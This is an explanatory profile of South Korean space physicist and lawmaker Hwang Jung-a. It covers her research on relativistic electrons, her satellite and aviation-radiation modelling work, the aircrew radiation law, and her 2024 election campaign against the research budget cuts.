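# Hwang Jung-a: from space physicist to Democratic Party lawmaker

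## Who is Hwang Jung-a, and what did she study at KAIST?

Hwang Jung-a (황정아) is a South Korean space physicist and politician. She sits in the National Assembly, the country's parliament, as the Democratic Party member for Daejeon Yuseong-eul. The constituency is one of two in the Yuseong District of Daejeon, a city south of Seoul with many government research institutes. She won the seat in April 2024, and the party made her a spokesperson the same month, according to Asia Economy's *Hwang Jeong-a Elected as Member of the National Assembly*. She still held the seat on 3 December 2026, when *황정아, 출연연 예산 3.1조 반영…대전 현안 사업비 확보* (오, 2026) reported on her part in the national research budget. Before politics she was a researcher at the Korea Astronomy and Space Science Institute (KASI), where she worked on KREAM, a model of the cosmic radiation dose that people receive on aircraft, and SNIPE,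 a group of four small satellites. English-language sources also spell her name Hwang Jeong-a and Junga Hwang.

She comes from Yeosu, a port on the south coast, and went to Jeonnam Science High School. Asia Economy's *Minju Recruits Hwang Jeong-ah, Senior Researcher at the Astronomy Research Institute*, from January 2024, reports that all three of her degrees, including her doctorate, are from KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology), a research university in Daejeon. Money was part of the reason she chose KAIST. In Asia Economy's *[Power K-Women] What Pierced Through Life Is 'Challenge'*, a June 2024 interview, she recalled that her family was not well off and that KAIST charged no tuition, only a student council fee of about 500,000 won.

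People around her tried to talk her out of physics. In the interview, she gave two reasons for choosing it anyway. Physics is at the core of many other sciences, and she said nobody can build anything further without the basics. It was also her worst subject in high school, and the bad marks had hurt. By her account, 60 students entered the physics department with her in their second year and 20 graduated. She was a new lawmaker looking back on her life for a newspaper series about successful women, and the story has been tidied a little to fit. Her choice of physics led her to study how electrons near the Earth reach almost the speed of light.

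### Electrons and satellites

The Sun gives off a thin, constant stream of charged particles called the solar wind. The Earth's magnetic field deflects most of it, maintaining a region called the magnetosphere where that field controls how charged particles move. The solar wind compresses the magnetosphere on the day side and stretches it into a long tail on the night side. A layer of hot electrons and ions called the plasma sheet runs down the middle of the tail.

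Closer in, the field traps particles in two rings around the Earth, the inner and outer radiation belts, with a relatively empty slot between them. A trapped electron spirals around a magnetic field line while bouncing along it between the northern and southern hemispheres and drifting slowly eastward around the planet. The outer belt is more changeable than the inner one, and its population of fast electrons can grow or collapse within days. These changes are a large part of space weather, the Sun-driven disturbances in the particles and fields around the Earth that can harm satellites, communications and people.

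Physicists measure the energy of such particles in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt; a keV is a thousand electronvolts and an MeV is a million. At 1 MeV an electron travels at about 94% of the speed of light, which is why it is called relativistic. Electrons like this pass through the skin of a satellite and lodge in the insulation of cables and circuit boards. If charge builds up there faster than it can leak away, it causes a spark, which can disrupt or destroy the electronics. The duration of an event therefore matters as much as its peak, and in her thesis Hwang was concerned about events in which the flux (the number of electrons crossing a given area each second) stayed high for several days.

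### The doctoral thesis

Hwang submitted her thesis, *Dynamics of relativistic electrons*, to KAIST's physics department in February 2006. The library record lists Min Kyoung-Wook as her adviser. She set out to learn where relativistic electrons come from and what accelerates them (Hwang, 2006). An electron in the solar wind typically has about ten electronvolts of energy, so its energy has to increase by a factor of about 100,000 to reach 1 MeV, and much of that increase has to happen near the Earth.

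Hwang investigated substorms as a possible source of the starting material. In disturbed conditions, the magnetic tail stores energy, then abruptly releases it, throwing electrons of tens to hundreds of keV towards the Earth on the night side. A substorm lasts a few hours, while a geomagnetic storm is a larger disturbance that lasts for days and can contain many substorms. The idea that substorm electrons are the "seeds" of relativistic ones was already common, but Hwang, Min and colleagues pointed out in *A Correlation Study for Substorm Injection Electrons in Relativistic Electron Events* (2003) that nobody had tested it well against satellite data.

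They used data from three sets of American satellites. The GOES weather satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, recorded the relativistic electrons. Los Alamos laboratory satellites, in the same kind of orbit, recorded the slower injected electrons, sorted by energy into channels, and NOAA satellites added measurements from orbits over the poles. Two neighbouring channels, 105 to 150 keV and 150 to 225 keV, tracked the later rise in relativistic electrons best. Together they make up the 105 to 225 keV range in the thesis, so the limits of that range reflect how the instrument divided up energies, not necessarily a physical boundary. Electrons in that range already move at 56% to 72% of the speed of light.

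A stronger result was that no relativistic electron event followed when the flux in those two channels stayed low, however strong the slow magnetic waves that many physicists thought caused the acceleration. Those waves were common throughout the outer belt, both during and outside storms, so they could not explain why the events cluster in storms. Hwang and her co-authors suggested that the events cluster because substorms during a storm deliver more seed electrons.

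Seeds still need something to accelerate them, and the thesis takes up two kinds of wave.

Pc-5 waves are slow pulsations of the Earth's magnetic field in the ultra-low-frequency (ULF) range. Their frequency is 2 to 7 millihertz, so one cycle takes between about two and a half and eight minutes. A 1 MeV electron at the distance of the GOES satellites drifts around the Earth in roughly ten minutes. These periods are close enough for an electron to meet the wave's electric field repeatedly at the same point in its cycle, and each push shifts the electron across magnetic field lines. An electron that moves inward enters a stronger magnetic field and gains energy. Physicists call this process radial diffusion.

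Whistler chorus waves have much higher frequencies, at hundreds to thousands of cycles per second. Played through a loudspeaker, they sound like birds at dawn. Their frequency is close to the rate at which electrons spiral around the magnetic field, so they can accelerate an electron without first moving it inward. *Thunderstorms, lightning, sprites and magnetospheric whistler-mode radio waves* (2009) describes chorus as transferring energy to relativistic electrons from electrons of about 10 to 100 keV, most of which then fall into the atmosphere. Chorus also causes short bursts of electron loss, which could empty the outer belt of MeV electrons in one to two days, according to an estimate cited in *Space Plasma Physics* (2022), a review of the field. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from strong chorus alone whether the belt is about to gain or lose electrons.

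Hwang examined both waves in two cases, one with a relativistic electron event and one without. Hwang, Min and colleagues had used the same design two years earlier in *A CASE STUDY TO DETERMINE THE RELATIONSHIP OF RELATIVISTIC ELECTRON EVENTS* (2004), which compared two storms from 1997. The September storm was larger by the usual measure, the Dst index, which records how much a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator. It also had more ULF power. But the smaller storm, in May, produced the relativistic electrons, and it had more seed electrons. September's waves seem to have hardened the spectrum, raising the share of higher-energy electrons among those present without adding enough of them to count as an event.

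Two storms are a small sample, and storms differ in more ways than these. *A correlation study of substorm injections and ULF power*, a conference abstract from April 2004, gives some support for the same division between seeds and waves. It reports that electrons of about 100 keV correlate with the flux level, while ULF power correlates with the hardening. In the thesis, Hwang concluded that ULF and chorus waves can both supply the energy, while the number of relativistic electrons is "more or less related" to the number of seeds. The cautious wording is reasonable because electrons of around 100 keV are also among those that give chorus waves their energy. A correlation between seeds and relativistic electrons therefore cannot by itself show whether the seeds became the relativistic electrons, supplied energy to the waves, or did both.

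The last part of the thesis is a statistical study of the relativistic electron events of the second half of 2003, a period that included some of the most violent storms of that solar cycle. Hwang studied how chorus depends on substorms and found that chorus driven directly by them occurs mainly near local midnight, on the side of the Earth facing away from the Sun, where injected electrons arrive. The effects of convection, the large-scale circulation of plasma that the solar wind sets up, appeared at almost all local times.

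She also found that chorus was intense in the growth phase, while the tail was still storing energy, and weakened once the substorm broke out. The decline took about 15 to 30 minutes, roughly the time that electrons from the plasma sheet need to drift away from the dawn side. If injections were the main source of chorus, one would expect the waves to strengthen after the outbreak. Convection may instead generate much of the chorus before the outbreak.

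Later research has tended to support the emphasis on seed electrons. *Highly relativistic electron flux enhancement during the weak geomagnetic storm* (2019) traces an episode in April and May 2017 stage by stage. A fast stream of solar wind set off a series of intense substorms, which raised the supply of seed electrons. Chorus waves accelerated these to relativistic energies between 21 and 25 April, and Pc-5 waves, strongest at 2 to 3.5 millihertz, then carried them inward and raised their energies further. The storm was weak, which agrees with Hwang's finding from the pair of 1997 storms that a storm's size is a poor guide to the electrons it will produce. The episode also suggests that the two types of wave, often presented as rival explanations, can work one after the other. The global models that forecasters use for the electron belts now include chorus.

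### STSAT-1 and the question of who led

While she was analysing data from American satellites, Hwang was also working on instruments for a Korean one, STSAT-1. The country's first science and technology satellite, it was called KAISTSAT-4 during development, and Koreans also know it as Uribyol 4, "Our Star 4". It was the fourth satellite that KAIST developed. In *STSAT-1 observations of the polar region*, her adviser Min explains that these satellites were partly teaching projects, built with graduate students and relatively cheap parts. The first three were meant to establish the technology, and with STSAT-1 the aim shifted to science. It entered orbit on 27 September 2003 at an altitude of 685 km, passing over the polar regions.

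Its main instrument had little to do with Hwang's electrons. This was a spectrograph for far-ultraviolet light, and its principal job was to survey hot gas in the Galaxy, though it could also look down at auroras. The electron detectors belonged to a smaller set of instruments, the Space Physics Package. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2000), in *과학위성 1호의 우주 플라즈마 관측 시스템*, described the four plasma instruments then under development, when the team still expected a launch in 2002:

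- an electrostatic analyser, for the low-energy electrons that cause auroras (100 eV to 20 keV in the version that flew);
- a solid-state telescope, for faster electrons (170 to 360 keV);
- a Langmuir probe, for the cool electrons of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere;
- a magnetometer, for disturbances in the magnetic field.

The telescope's range overlaps the upper part of Hwang's seed energies, but the GOES and Los Alamos satellites were far out in the belt, while STSAT-1 flew beneath it and detected electrons falling into the atmosphere. One of the telescope's two detectors could point along the magnetic field and the other across it, which helped separate falling electrons from trapped ones. The telescope detected microbursts, which are showers of electrons, lasting less than 50 milliseconds. Min notes that this is much faster than the gradual scattering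 that theorists had proposed as their cause.

According to Min, the satellite operated until May 2005. KASI's *Development and Data Analysis of the Far-Ultraviolet Imaging Spectrograph aboard STSAT-1* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave, says that it worked for about a year and that faults in power supply and attitude control limited what it could observe. The data still led to more than 50 papers in international journals.

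Hwang co-authored several studies that used the electron data, including one that is somewhat at odds with her thesis. Eight months after she submitted the thesis, Lee, Parks and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Space Weather and Relativistic Electron Enhancement* that existing theories had failed to explain fast increases in relativistic electrons. During an event on 13 October 2004, STSAT-1 had recorded intense showers near midnight in both of its energy ranges at once. They proposed that injection from the plasma sheet might itself be the primary source of the 1 MeV electrons, which would give waves a smaller role. Hwang was the last of eight authors. She was the fourth author of a later paper, *Non‐stormtime injection of energetic particles into the slot‐region*, in which Park, Min and colleagues (2010) reported electrons of 100 to 400 keV in the slot between the belts for several hours on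 24 February 2004, when there was no storm. KASI also drew on the telescope's design for the electron detector on SNIPE, according to KASI's *satellite instrument*.

When the Democratic Party recruited Hwang in January 2024, an Asia Economy profile credited her with leading the development of the satellite's payload, the instruments it carried. She has a smaller part in the team's own publications. *Preliminary Analysis of the Development and Operation of the Space Science Payloads* (Seon, Min and colleagues, 1999), an early plan, has nine authors, and *ESA(Electro-Static Analyzer) on the KAISTSAT-4* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2000), on the electrostatic analyser, has eight. Hwang is not among them. In October 2000 she was seventh of eight authors on an abstract, *Space Plasma Instrumentation on KAISTSAT-4* (선, 신 and colleagues, 2000), whose first author was again Jongho Seon (선종호). Two months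 later she was first author of the paper on all four plasma instruments. She was then fourth of five on *ElectroStatic Analyzer(ESA) for KAISTSAT-4* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2003).

Author order is a rough guide to who ran a project, since the first author is often whoever wrote the text. More direct evidence comes from the staff page of Seon's laboratory at Kyung Hee University, where he is now a professor. The page, 우주탑재체 연구실's *People*, lists him as a former team leader of the Space Science Payload Team at KAIST's satellite centre. The entry is undated, but the papers of 1999 and 2000 show that he was at the satellite centre, and was first author, while the instruments were being developed. None of these papers connects Hwang with the ultraviolet spectrograph, the largest part of the science. She was a student who worked on the plasma instruments and was lead author of the paper that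 introduced them, so "leading the development" of the payload greatly overstates her role.

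## What did she research at KASI, and how did she bring it to the public?

Hwang was at KASI by April 2010, when *Recent International Activity of KASI for Space Weather Research* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2010) listed her among its researchers, and she was still there when the Democratic Party recruited her in January 2024. She also taught, and by 2014 her papers gave a second affiliation, the University of Science and Technology (UST), a graduate university whose students train inside government research institutes. KAIST's aerospace engineering department made her an adjunct professor on 1 August 2022, according to KAIST's *Dr. Hwang Jung-A appointed as an adjunct professor* (2022). Some of her teaching contributed to her research. Jaeyoung Kwak, a UST graduate student, checked KREAM against real measurements and co-authored two of her papers on radiation in aircraft.

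### SNIPE

STSAT-1 had detected microbursts of electrons, but a single satellite could not show how wide the bursts were. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 km a second, and its electron count can jump and then drop in the same way whether it crosses a narrow, steady stream of electrons or a wide burst starts and stops around it. In *Small scale magNetospheric and Ionospheric Plasma Experiments; SNIPE mission*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2017) called this problem "space-time ambiguity" and proposed to solve it with several satellites flying close together.

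A second satellite following 10 km behind the first reaches any given spot about 1.3 seconds later. If both record the jump at the same place, the structure is steady, but if they record it at the same moment in two different places, the burst was wide and brief. Earlier groups of satellites had generally flown more than 100 km apart, too far to study the structures that interested the KASI team, which were between 100 metres and 10 km across. These included patches of dense plasma over the poles, "bubbles" in the plasma at low latitudes, and microbursts.

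In 2017 the team planned to launch four satellites of about 10 kg each in 2020, flying in two pairs at an altitude of 700 km. Each would carry an electron detector, a Langmuir probe and a magnetometer, taking about 16 readings a second. At orbital speed that is about one reading every 470 metres, too coarse for one satellite to pick out the smallest structures on the team's list.

By 2022 the plan had changed. *SNIPE Mission for Space Weather Research* (2022) gives an altitude of about 500 km and distances between satellites of 10 km to more than 1,000 km. The satellites would start in single file and later spread out side by side. They would also carry modules for the Iridium satellite network, so that the team could send new commands when a geomagnetic storm began. A Russian Soyuz rocket was to launch them from Baikonur in the first half of 2023. A Korean rocket, Nuri, launched them instead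 on 25 May 2023.

One satellite was probably lost at once. nanosats.eu's *KASI Sat*, a database entry last updated in May 2024, has a question mark beside the status of all four:

| Satellite | Probable status in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| SNIPE 1 | Power trouble, not working normally |
| SNIPE 2 | Working |
| SNIPE 3 | Never left the rocket |
| SNIPE 4 | Working |

Kwak, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a more positive account in *Korea's LEO Satellite Explorations of the Earth's Ionosphere and Thermosphere*. They describe three satellites flying in formation, and say the mission made good observations of the big storms of May and October 2024 and was still operating in January 2025. They do not mention the power trouble, so it is hard to know how much SNIPE 1 contributed. KASI has since begun work on SNIPE-2, which will have six satellites.

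The Democratic Party credited Hwang with leading the work on SNIPE, as it did with STSAT-1. The claim is more plausible for SNIPE, since she was by then an established scientist and the first author of the 2017 abstract. But her KASI colleague Jaejin Lee, the abstract's second author, is first author of several other papers and talks on the mission. No leader is named in any of the three SNIPE publications above. Hwang was one of the main scientists on SNIPE, but the evidence that she led it is no better than the evidence that Lee did.

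### Radiation on polar flights

Her work on aircraft began with a change in airline routes. In August 2006, Korean Air started flying over the Arctic from the eastern United States to Seoul, and Asiana Airlines followed in 2009. *Radiation Protection Activities for Aircrew in Korea*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, puts the time saved at about 30 minutes a flight. *A Study on the Reduction of Cosmic Radiation Exposure by Flight Crew* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2020) reports that some of the pilots objected that the route would expose them to more cosmic radiation. A television programme took up the issue.

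The worry had a physical basis. The Earth's magnetic field gives much less protection from charged particles near the poles, and airliners fly above most of the atmosphere that shields people on the ground. Physicists measure the dose to the body in sieverts, which account for how harmful each type of radiation is. The annual limit for the public is 1 millisievert (mSv), or 1,000 microsieverts (µSv), on top of natural background radiation.

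In 2009, in a project for the transport ministry, Hwang and her colleagues took radiation detectors on six Korean Boeing 747 flights. She was first author of the resulting paper, *Space Radiation Measurement on the Polar Route onboard the Korean Commercial Flights* (2010). The measured dose averaged 84.7 µSv on three flights from New York over the Arctic, close to the 84.9 µSv estimated by CARI-6M, a US Federal Aviation Administration program. The match was partly luck, because doses on the three flights ranged from 76 to 92 µSv. On the three outward flights across the North Pacific, the measured dose averaged about 74 µSv, but the program estimated only 64.

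The paper also found that avoiding the Arctic on the way home made little difference to the radiation dose. A polar flight passes through stronger radiation but is shorter, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Most of the dose comes from flying a long way at high latitudes, whether or not the aircraft crosses the polar region.

Hwang, Dokgo and colleagues extended this to whole networks in *Modeling of Space Radiation Exposure Estimation Program for Pilots, Crew and Passengers* (2014). They used CARI-6M and a year of flight records from 2012 to calculate the average dose per flight on each route.

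| Route, one way | Average dose (µSv) |
|---|---|
| New York to Seoul, polar | 79.3 |
| New York to Seoul, non-polar | 69.5 |
| Seoul–London | 57.7 |
| Seoul–Los Angeles | 41.7 |
| Seoul–Auckland | 27.3 |
| Seoul–Tokyo | 4.4 |
| Seoul–Beijing | 3.1 |

The highest dose on a single polar flight was 103 µSv, so ten such flights would take a passenger past the public limit. Over the year, just over half of the 7,463 cabin crew in the records received more than 3 mSv. Pilots' doses clustered around 0.7 mSv for those who flew mainly domestic routes and around 3.5 mSv for those who flew mainly international ones. Two pilots received more than 5 mSv, and nobody reached 6 mSv.

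### How KREAM works

CARI-6M includes only galactic cosmic rays, which come from outside the solar system and change slowly, and it relies on a measure of solar activity that the FAA updates once a month. It therefore misses the bursts of fast protons from solar eruptions, which can raise the dose within hours. Hwang, Dokgo and colleagues (2014) wrote in *KREAM* that they had begun their own model in 2013 with money from the Korea Meteorological Administration. They finished it in 2015. KASI's *Members* names Hwang as a principal investigator who oversaw every stage from planning to verification, so her leading role is much better documented here than in the satellite work.

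The calculation starts with particles arriving from space, mostly protons. According to KASI's *KREAM*, the program takes the galactic part from a prediction model and the solar part from satellite measurements, then combines them into one spectrum, a count of protons at each energy. The solar data refresh about every five minutes.

KREAM then calculates which protons get through the Earth's magnetic field. A particle's rigidity, which is its momentum divided by its electric charge, measures how strongly it resists being bent by a magnetic field. Each place on Earth has a cutoff rigidity, and particles below it cannot reach the atmosphere there. Near the magnetic equator, a proton arriving from directly overhead needs roughly 14 billion electronvolts of energy to get through. Near the magnetic poles, the cutoff falls almost to zero.

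The protons that get through strike atoms in the air and produce showers of other particles, which are mainly neutrons at the height where airliners fly. KREAM simulates these showers with GEANT4, a widely used physics program that tracks particles one at a time and draws the outcome of each collision at random from known probabilities. A second program, NRLMSIS-00, supplies the density and composition of the air at each height. The 2014 design divided the lowest 100 km of the atmosphere into 100 layers.

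The air's density strongly affected where the shower broke out. In a test with a proton of 10 billion electronvolts, Hwang and her co-authors first gave the whole column of air its ground-level density, and the shower broke out at the very top. With realistic densities, it broke out between 10 and 20 km, where long-haul aircraft cruise. They also put a layer of water at the bottom, because some particles bounce off the sea and travel back up.

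A full GEANT4 run takes days, which is no use for a flight in progress. The team therefore ran the simulations in advance and stored the results in tables. The stored results work like this:

F₂(e₂) = Σ D(e₁, e₂) × F₁(e₁)

F₁ is the number of incoming particles at energy e₁, and D is the number of secondary particles of energy e₂ that each one produces at a given height. Adding up the secondary particles over all incoming energies gives F₂, the number that reach the aircraft. KREAM multiplies this by standard conversion factors from the International Commission on Radiological Protection to get a dose, then adds up the dose along the aircraft's route. KASI also publishes a world map of the dose at an altitude of 11 km on the KREAM website, which was still running in November 2026.

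### How accurate is it?

In *Validation of KREAM Based on In-Situ Measurements of Aviation Radiation* (2020), Hwang, Kwak and colleagues compared the KREAM model with readings from Liulin, a Bulgarian silicon detector, on commercial flights. Hwang was first author, and at least three of the four authors worked on KREAM, so independent tests carry more weight.

*Developments of Space Radiation Dosimeter using Commercial Si Radiation Sensor* (Cheon and Kim, 2023) reports one of these. Cheon and Kim carried a home-made detector on a flight from Dubai to Incheon, Seoul's main airport, on 13 and 14 May 2023 and measured 27.5 µSv over nearly eight hours. KREAM gave 24.4 µSv, a difference of about 12%. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single flight at fairly low latitudes. Cheon and Kim were also using KREAM to check their detector, so a shared error could have gone unnoticed.

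*Empirical Study on the Value Comparison Between Cosmic Radiation Measuring Instruments* (Kim and Choi, 2023) reports a harder test of KREAM, using Liulin and a detector built by KASI on two round trips to Los Angeles in February 2021. KREAM's estimates were lower than both instruments' readings on all four flights, by 5 to 16 µSv, or between 7% and 21% of the measured dose. CARI-6M's estimates were slightly lower still. Korean safety guidelines allow an error of 20%, so most of KREAM's results would pass. Kim and Choi were still concerned, because if a model always underestimates the dose, crews receive more radiation than their records show.

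The weather agency found the same tendency. In *Radiation exposure estimation and information service*, Lee and Kim compared three models with measurements from aircraft. On average, KREAM's estimates were 8.0 µSv too low, compared with 7.4 for NASA's model, NAIRAS, and 11.2 for CARI-7, the FAA's newer program. CARI-7 followed changes in the measurements most closely and KREAM least closely, though the difference was small. All three models underestimated high dose rates. KREAM is roughly as good as the American models on ordinary days, and its main advantage should come during solar storms, which none of these comparisons tested separately.

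### The law on aircrew radiation

Hwang's research reached the public mainly through the campaign to protect aircrew. South Korea's law on everyday radiation covers natural radioactive materials and consumer products as well as cosmic rays. According to Kim and Choi, the push for it began in 2008. While the bill was still before the National Assembly, Lee and colleagues, with Hwang as second author, set out what they had recommended to the government:

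- a guideline of 6 mSv a year for aircrew, and less than 1 mSv for pregnant women;
- a model to keep track of doses, with the effects of space weather included;
- education for crews;
- continued measurements on flights.

The law came into force on 26 July 2012, and the transport ministry added rules for aircrew in 2013, but for years the 6 mSv figure was only advice. In 2020 Junho Hwang reported a Democratic Party lawmaker's complaint that two government bodies shared responsibility and left gaps between them, in the Asia Economy article *Flight Attendants Unprotected Against Radiation... Exposure Levels Up to 5.8 Times Higher*. Former crew members had also begun to claim compensation for illness, including a flight attendant with leukaemia who applied in June 2018. Kim and Choi connect these claims with the decision to tighten the law in 2022.

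The new rules took effect in 2023. Airlines must change the routes or cut the flights of crew members at risk of exceeding 6 mSv in a year, as The Korea Times' *Korea to tighten regulations to curb flight attendants radiation exposure* reported. They must also provide health checks and radiation training for crews on international flights, and face fines of up to 6 million won (about $4,600) for violations.

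The law came into force in 2012 and the binding limit in 2023, which does not match Hwang's statement that it took nearly ten years from 2007 to bring the law into effect. Her team recommended the 6 mSv limit more than a decade before it became compulsory, and its measurements gave officials data they could use. But the sick crew members and the lawmakers who took up their cause also deserve a good share of the credit for the tougher rules.

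The limit may not change much in practice. Ahn, Kim and Choi published the doses at one large airline from 2010 to 2018, and the highest for any crew member in any year was 5.66 mSv, so a limit of 6 mSv would not have grounded anyone. It does stop doses from climbing further, which was a real possibility because the average for cabin crew had risen from 2.65 to 2.97 mSv over the period. Part of that rise came from a quieter Sun, whose weaker solar wind lets more galactic cosmic rays through. Airlines can cut doses by flying lower, although this burns more fuel. Ahn, Kim and Choi calculated that a drop of 2,000 feet would reduce doses by about 13%.

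How much harm these doses do is uncertain. In 2023 a state compensation panel attributed a former Korean Air flight attendant's death from stomach cancer to cosmic radiation, the first such decision in the country, according to The Korea Times' *1st industrial death linked to cosmic radiation recognized* (2023). The attendant had flown about 1,022 hours a year from 1995 to 2021. At 3 mSv a year, which is close to the cabin crew average, the total dose would be about 80 mSv. Ahn, Kim and Choi note that scientists cannot estimate the risk accurately below 100 mSv, because any extra cancers cannot be distinguished from those with other causes.

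Hwang also wanted the law to cover crews on domestic flights. *Analysis of Cosmic Radiation Exposure for Domestic Flight Crews in Korea* (Ahn, Hwang et al., 2022) had a pilot as first author and Hwang as corresponding author. Domestic flights are short and low, and the team measured only 0.26 to 0.66 µSv on each. They argued that the doses add up over hundreds of flights, and gave an average of 0.5 to 0.8 mSv a year, not far below the public limit.

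The paper's data do not support that average. The paper lists ten crew members with a mean dose of 0.43 mSv. Nine were below 0.5 mSv and one was at 0.999 mSv, so none was in the range of 0.5 to 0.8 mSv. Their total flying time averages three hours per domestic flight, but domestic routes take about one hour, which suggests that the totals include international flights. Elsewhere, the paper uses KREAM to estimate an annual dose of 0.08 to 0.16 mSv from domestic flights.

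The way airlines keep records is a better argument for the change. Many crew members fly both domestic and international routes, but airlines did not have to count the radiation dose from domestic flights. Airlines also calculated doses with different programs. Korean Air and Asiana used CARI-6M, while T'way Air and Eastar Jet used NAIRAS, which gave noticeably higher doses on the domestic routes in the study. Two people with the same flights could therefore have different doses on record, and Hwang and her co-authors asked for a single national standard.

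## Why did she enter politics, and how did she win Daejeon Yuseong-eul?

Hwang said she left science because the government cut the 2024 research budget. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who had taken office in May 2022, initiated the cut at a meeting on the national finances on 28 June 2023. He told the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, to reconsider state research projects from scratch. He also called for action against an "R&D cartel", by which he meant groups protecting their own interests in research funding. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the order was a surprise because Yoon had until then stressed the importance of research to Korea's future. The ministry withdrew its first draft of the budget, and scientific associations learned that they might lose up to 70% of their government support.

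The minister announced the new plan on 22 August. Spending on major research projects would fall by 13.9%, from 24.9 to 21.5 trillion won (about $16 billion), according to Park (2023) in *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget*. Daum News' *Careful approach needed for R&D budget* reports that Lee Jong-ho defended the plan by saying that enlarging a budget is easy but changing the system is hard, and that complacency and vested interests had grown along with the money. The ministry also wanted to stop research grants that worked as subsidies to companies, and to fund more joint research with foreign institutes.

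The minister had a case for reform, since a research budget can grow faster than anyone can spend it well, but he had a weaker case for doing it in two months. The ministry missed the deadline for submitting its research budget for the first time. Asia Economy's *First Science and Engineering Appointment in 11 Years* reported that on 1 November a science and engineering expert spoke at the annual hearing of the National Assembly's budget committee, the first to do so in about 11 years, and warned that last-minute revisions could make spending less efficient.

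The cut to the full research budget was larger than the cut to major projects alone. Asia Economy's *R&D Support Budget Controversy* cites finance ministry figures showing that the government proposed cutting 5.1626 trillion won, or 16.6%, and the Assembly restored 621.7 billion, about 12% of that. On 21 December 2023 lawmakers passed a research budget of 26.5 trillion won. Daum News' *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023) puts the final cut at 4.6 trillion won and calls it the first in 33 years. Hwang also used the 4.6 trillion figure, which matches, within rounding, the cut of about 4.54 trillion that the finance ministry's figures imply.

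Most of the restored money went to protect jobs. Funding for continuing projects in basic research would have shrunk by about 25% under the government's proposal, but shrank by about 10% after the Assembly's changes, according to Asia Economy's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won*. There was also 45 billion won for a new programme for postdoctoral researchers, 10 billion more for graduate students and 178.2 billion for research staff at companies. The budget for research that scientists propose themselves rose by 40 billion won to 2.63 trillion. The government could say it had protected basic science, although researchers partway through a project could still have about 10% less to spend than the year before.

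By then, Yoon's own side had grown uneasy. In early November, Song Eon-seog, a lawmaker in Yoon's People Power Party, said the party would ask "strongly" for more money to pay young researchers (The Korea Times, 2023). On 5 January 2024, Yoon promised scientists that he would drastically increase research spending during his term. Asia Economy's *Science and Technology Sector Pacified by Yoon* interpreted this as an attempt to calm them before April's general election. Three days later, the Democratic Party, then the main opposition, presented Hwang as a new member.

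### The sixth recruit

Before an election, Korean parties seek out people from outside politics and introduce them to the press one at a time as "talent recruits". Hwang was the Democratic Party's sixth recruit for the 2024 election. At her ceremony in the National Assembly on 8 January, the party's floor leader, Hong Ik-pyo, helped her into a jacket for the cameras.

She told the audience that she had worked as a scientist and teacher for more than 20 years, and that Korean researchers now felt helpless and disgusted with themselves. She said the cartel charge was so appalling that it was hard even to talk about, and that it had trampled on the morale of the people who had made Korea one of the world's top seven space powers. She blamed the 4.6 trillion won cut on Yoon's remark about research money being carved up. Because of it, she said, academics had already let staff go or stopped research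 altogether, Asia Economy reported.

She gave no numbers for the lost jobs, and the budget year had begun only eight days earlier. But the danger was real enough for the government to set aside money against it. Five months later, in Asia Economy's *Assemblywoman Hwang Jeong-a*, the June 2024 interview, she said she had watched researchers stop working in 2023 because of the cuts and had decided she needed "a bigger stage" to do anything about it.

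She also said she had thought about the party's offer for two months. If she decided shortly before the ceremony, the offer came around early November, while the Assembly was still working on the budget. The Democratic member for Yuseong-eul left the party a month later, so the party may have wanted her as a voice on science before it needed a candidate there.

The party focused on her record in space research when it introduced her, calling her an expert who could also make policy and the right person to build new industries on space science. Hong added that she was the real-life heroine of *KAIST*, a television drama about students at the university, and promised that the Democrats would make up for the damage the cuts had done. Hwang herself promised a comprehensive policy for the aerospace industry that day. Such a policy suited her own field but would have done little for most of the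 researchers who had lost funding, few of whom worked on rockets or satellites. Restoring research budgets became the larger theme of her campaign.

Yuseong-eul was the obvious place for that campaign because it contains the Daedeok research complex, a cluster of government institutes and company laboratories. Korea's public institutes get most of their money for particular projects and have little steady funding for salaries, so losing a project can put its staff's jobs at risk. The Assembly had added 38.8 billion won for the institutes, mainly to cover staff costs at those most dependent on project money. The research budget affected people's wages in Yuseong-eul, while elsewhere in the country it was one of many complaints about the government. The Democrats nominated Hwang there, and she campaigned as a scientist opposed to the cuts.

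### Lee Sang-min changes party

Her opponent, Lee Sang-min, was a lawyer born in Daejeon who had represented Yuseong for 20 years. He first won a seat there in 2004 for the Uri Party, a forerunner of the Democratic Party, and won the next four elections as well. He had changed party once before, in 2008, when his party refused to nominate him. He joined the Liberty Forward Party, a conservative party with its base in the region around Daejeon, and kept his seat.

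Lee Sang-min left the Democrats on 3 December 2023. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Rep. Lee Sang-min quits Democratic Party of Korea* (2023), he said the party had become one man's property under its leader, Lee Jae-myung. He also blamed the "Gaeddal", or "daughters of reform", fiercely loyal party members who had often attacked Lee Jae-myung's critics online. Three days later, two Daejeon city councillors, two Yuseong district councillors and 15 local party officers also left, according to Asia Economy's *After Lee Sang-min's Party Withdrawal*. Others in the party had similar complaints about the leader. Daum News' *Rift within main opposition party widens* reported that Lee Nak-yon, a former prime minister, was preparing to leave and start his own party, and that one of his allies said at least seven or eight sitting lawmakers were interested in joining it.

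Lee Sang-min had a harder time explaining why he then joined the People Power Party. He joined on 8 January 2024, the morning of Hwang's ceremony, saying that he was "entering the tiger's den to catch the tiger". Jang Kyung-tae, a member of the Democratic Party's leadership, had already asked whether the People Power Party was just as much Yoon's private property. In Asia Economy's *Sangmin Lee*, Lee answered that the president's wishes did carry great weight there, but that he saw people in the party trying to change this, and that it had nothing like the Gaeddal. He explained that the tiger stood for public sentiment and for leadership based on it.

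Lee also argued that, with three years left in Yoon's term, the People Power Party needed to become the largest party in the Assembly so that the country would have stable government. A member from the ruling party might have been useful to a district that depended on public money. But many voters there were angry with Yoon over their own budgets, and when an interviewer asked about criticising him, Lee said he first had to settle in and earn his new colleagues' trust.

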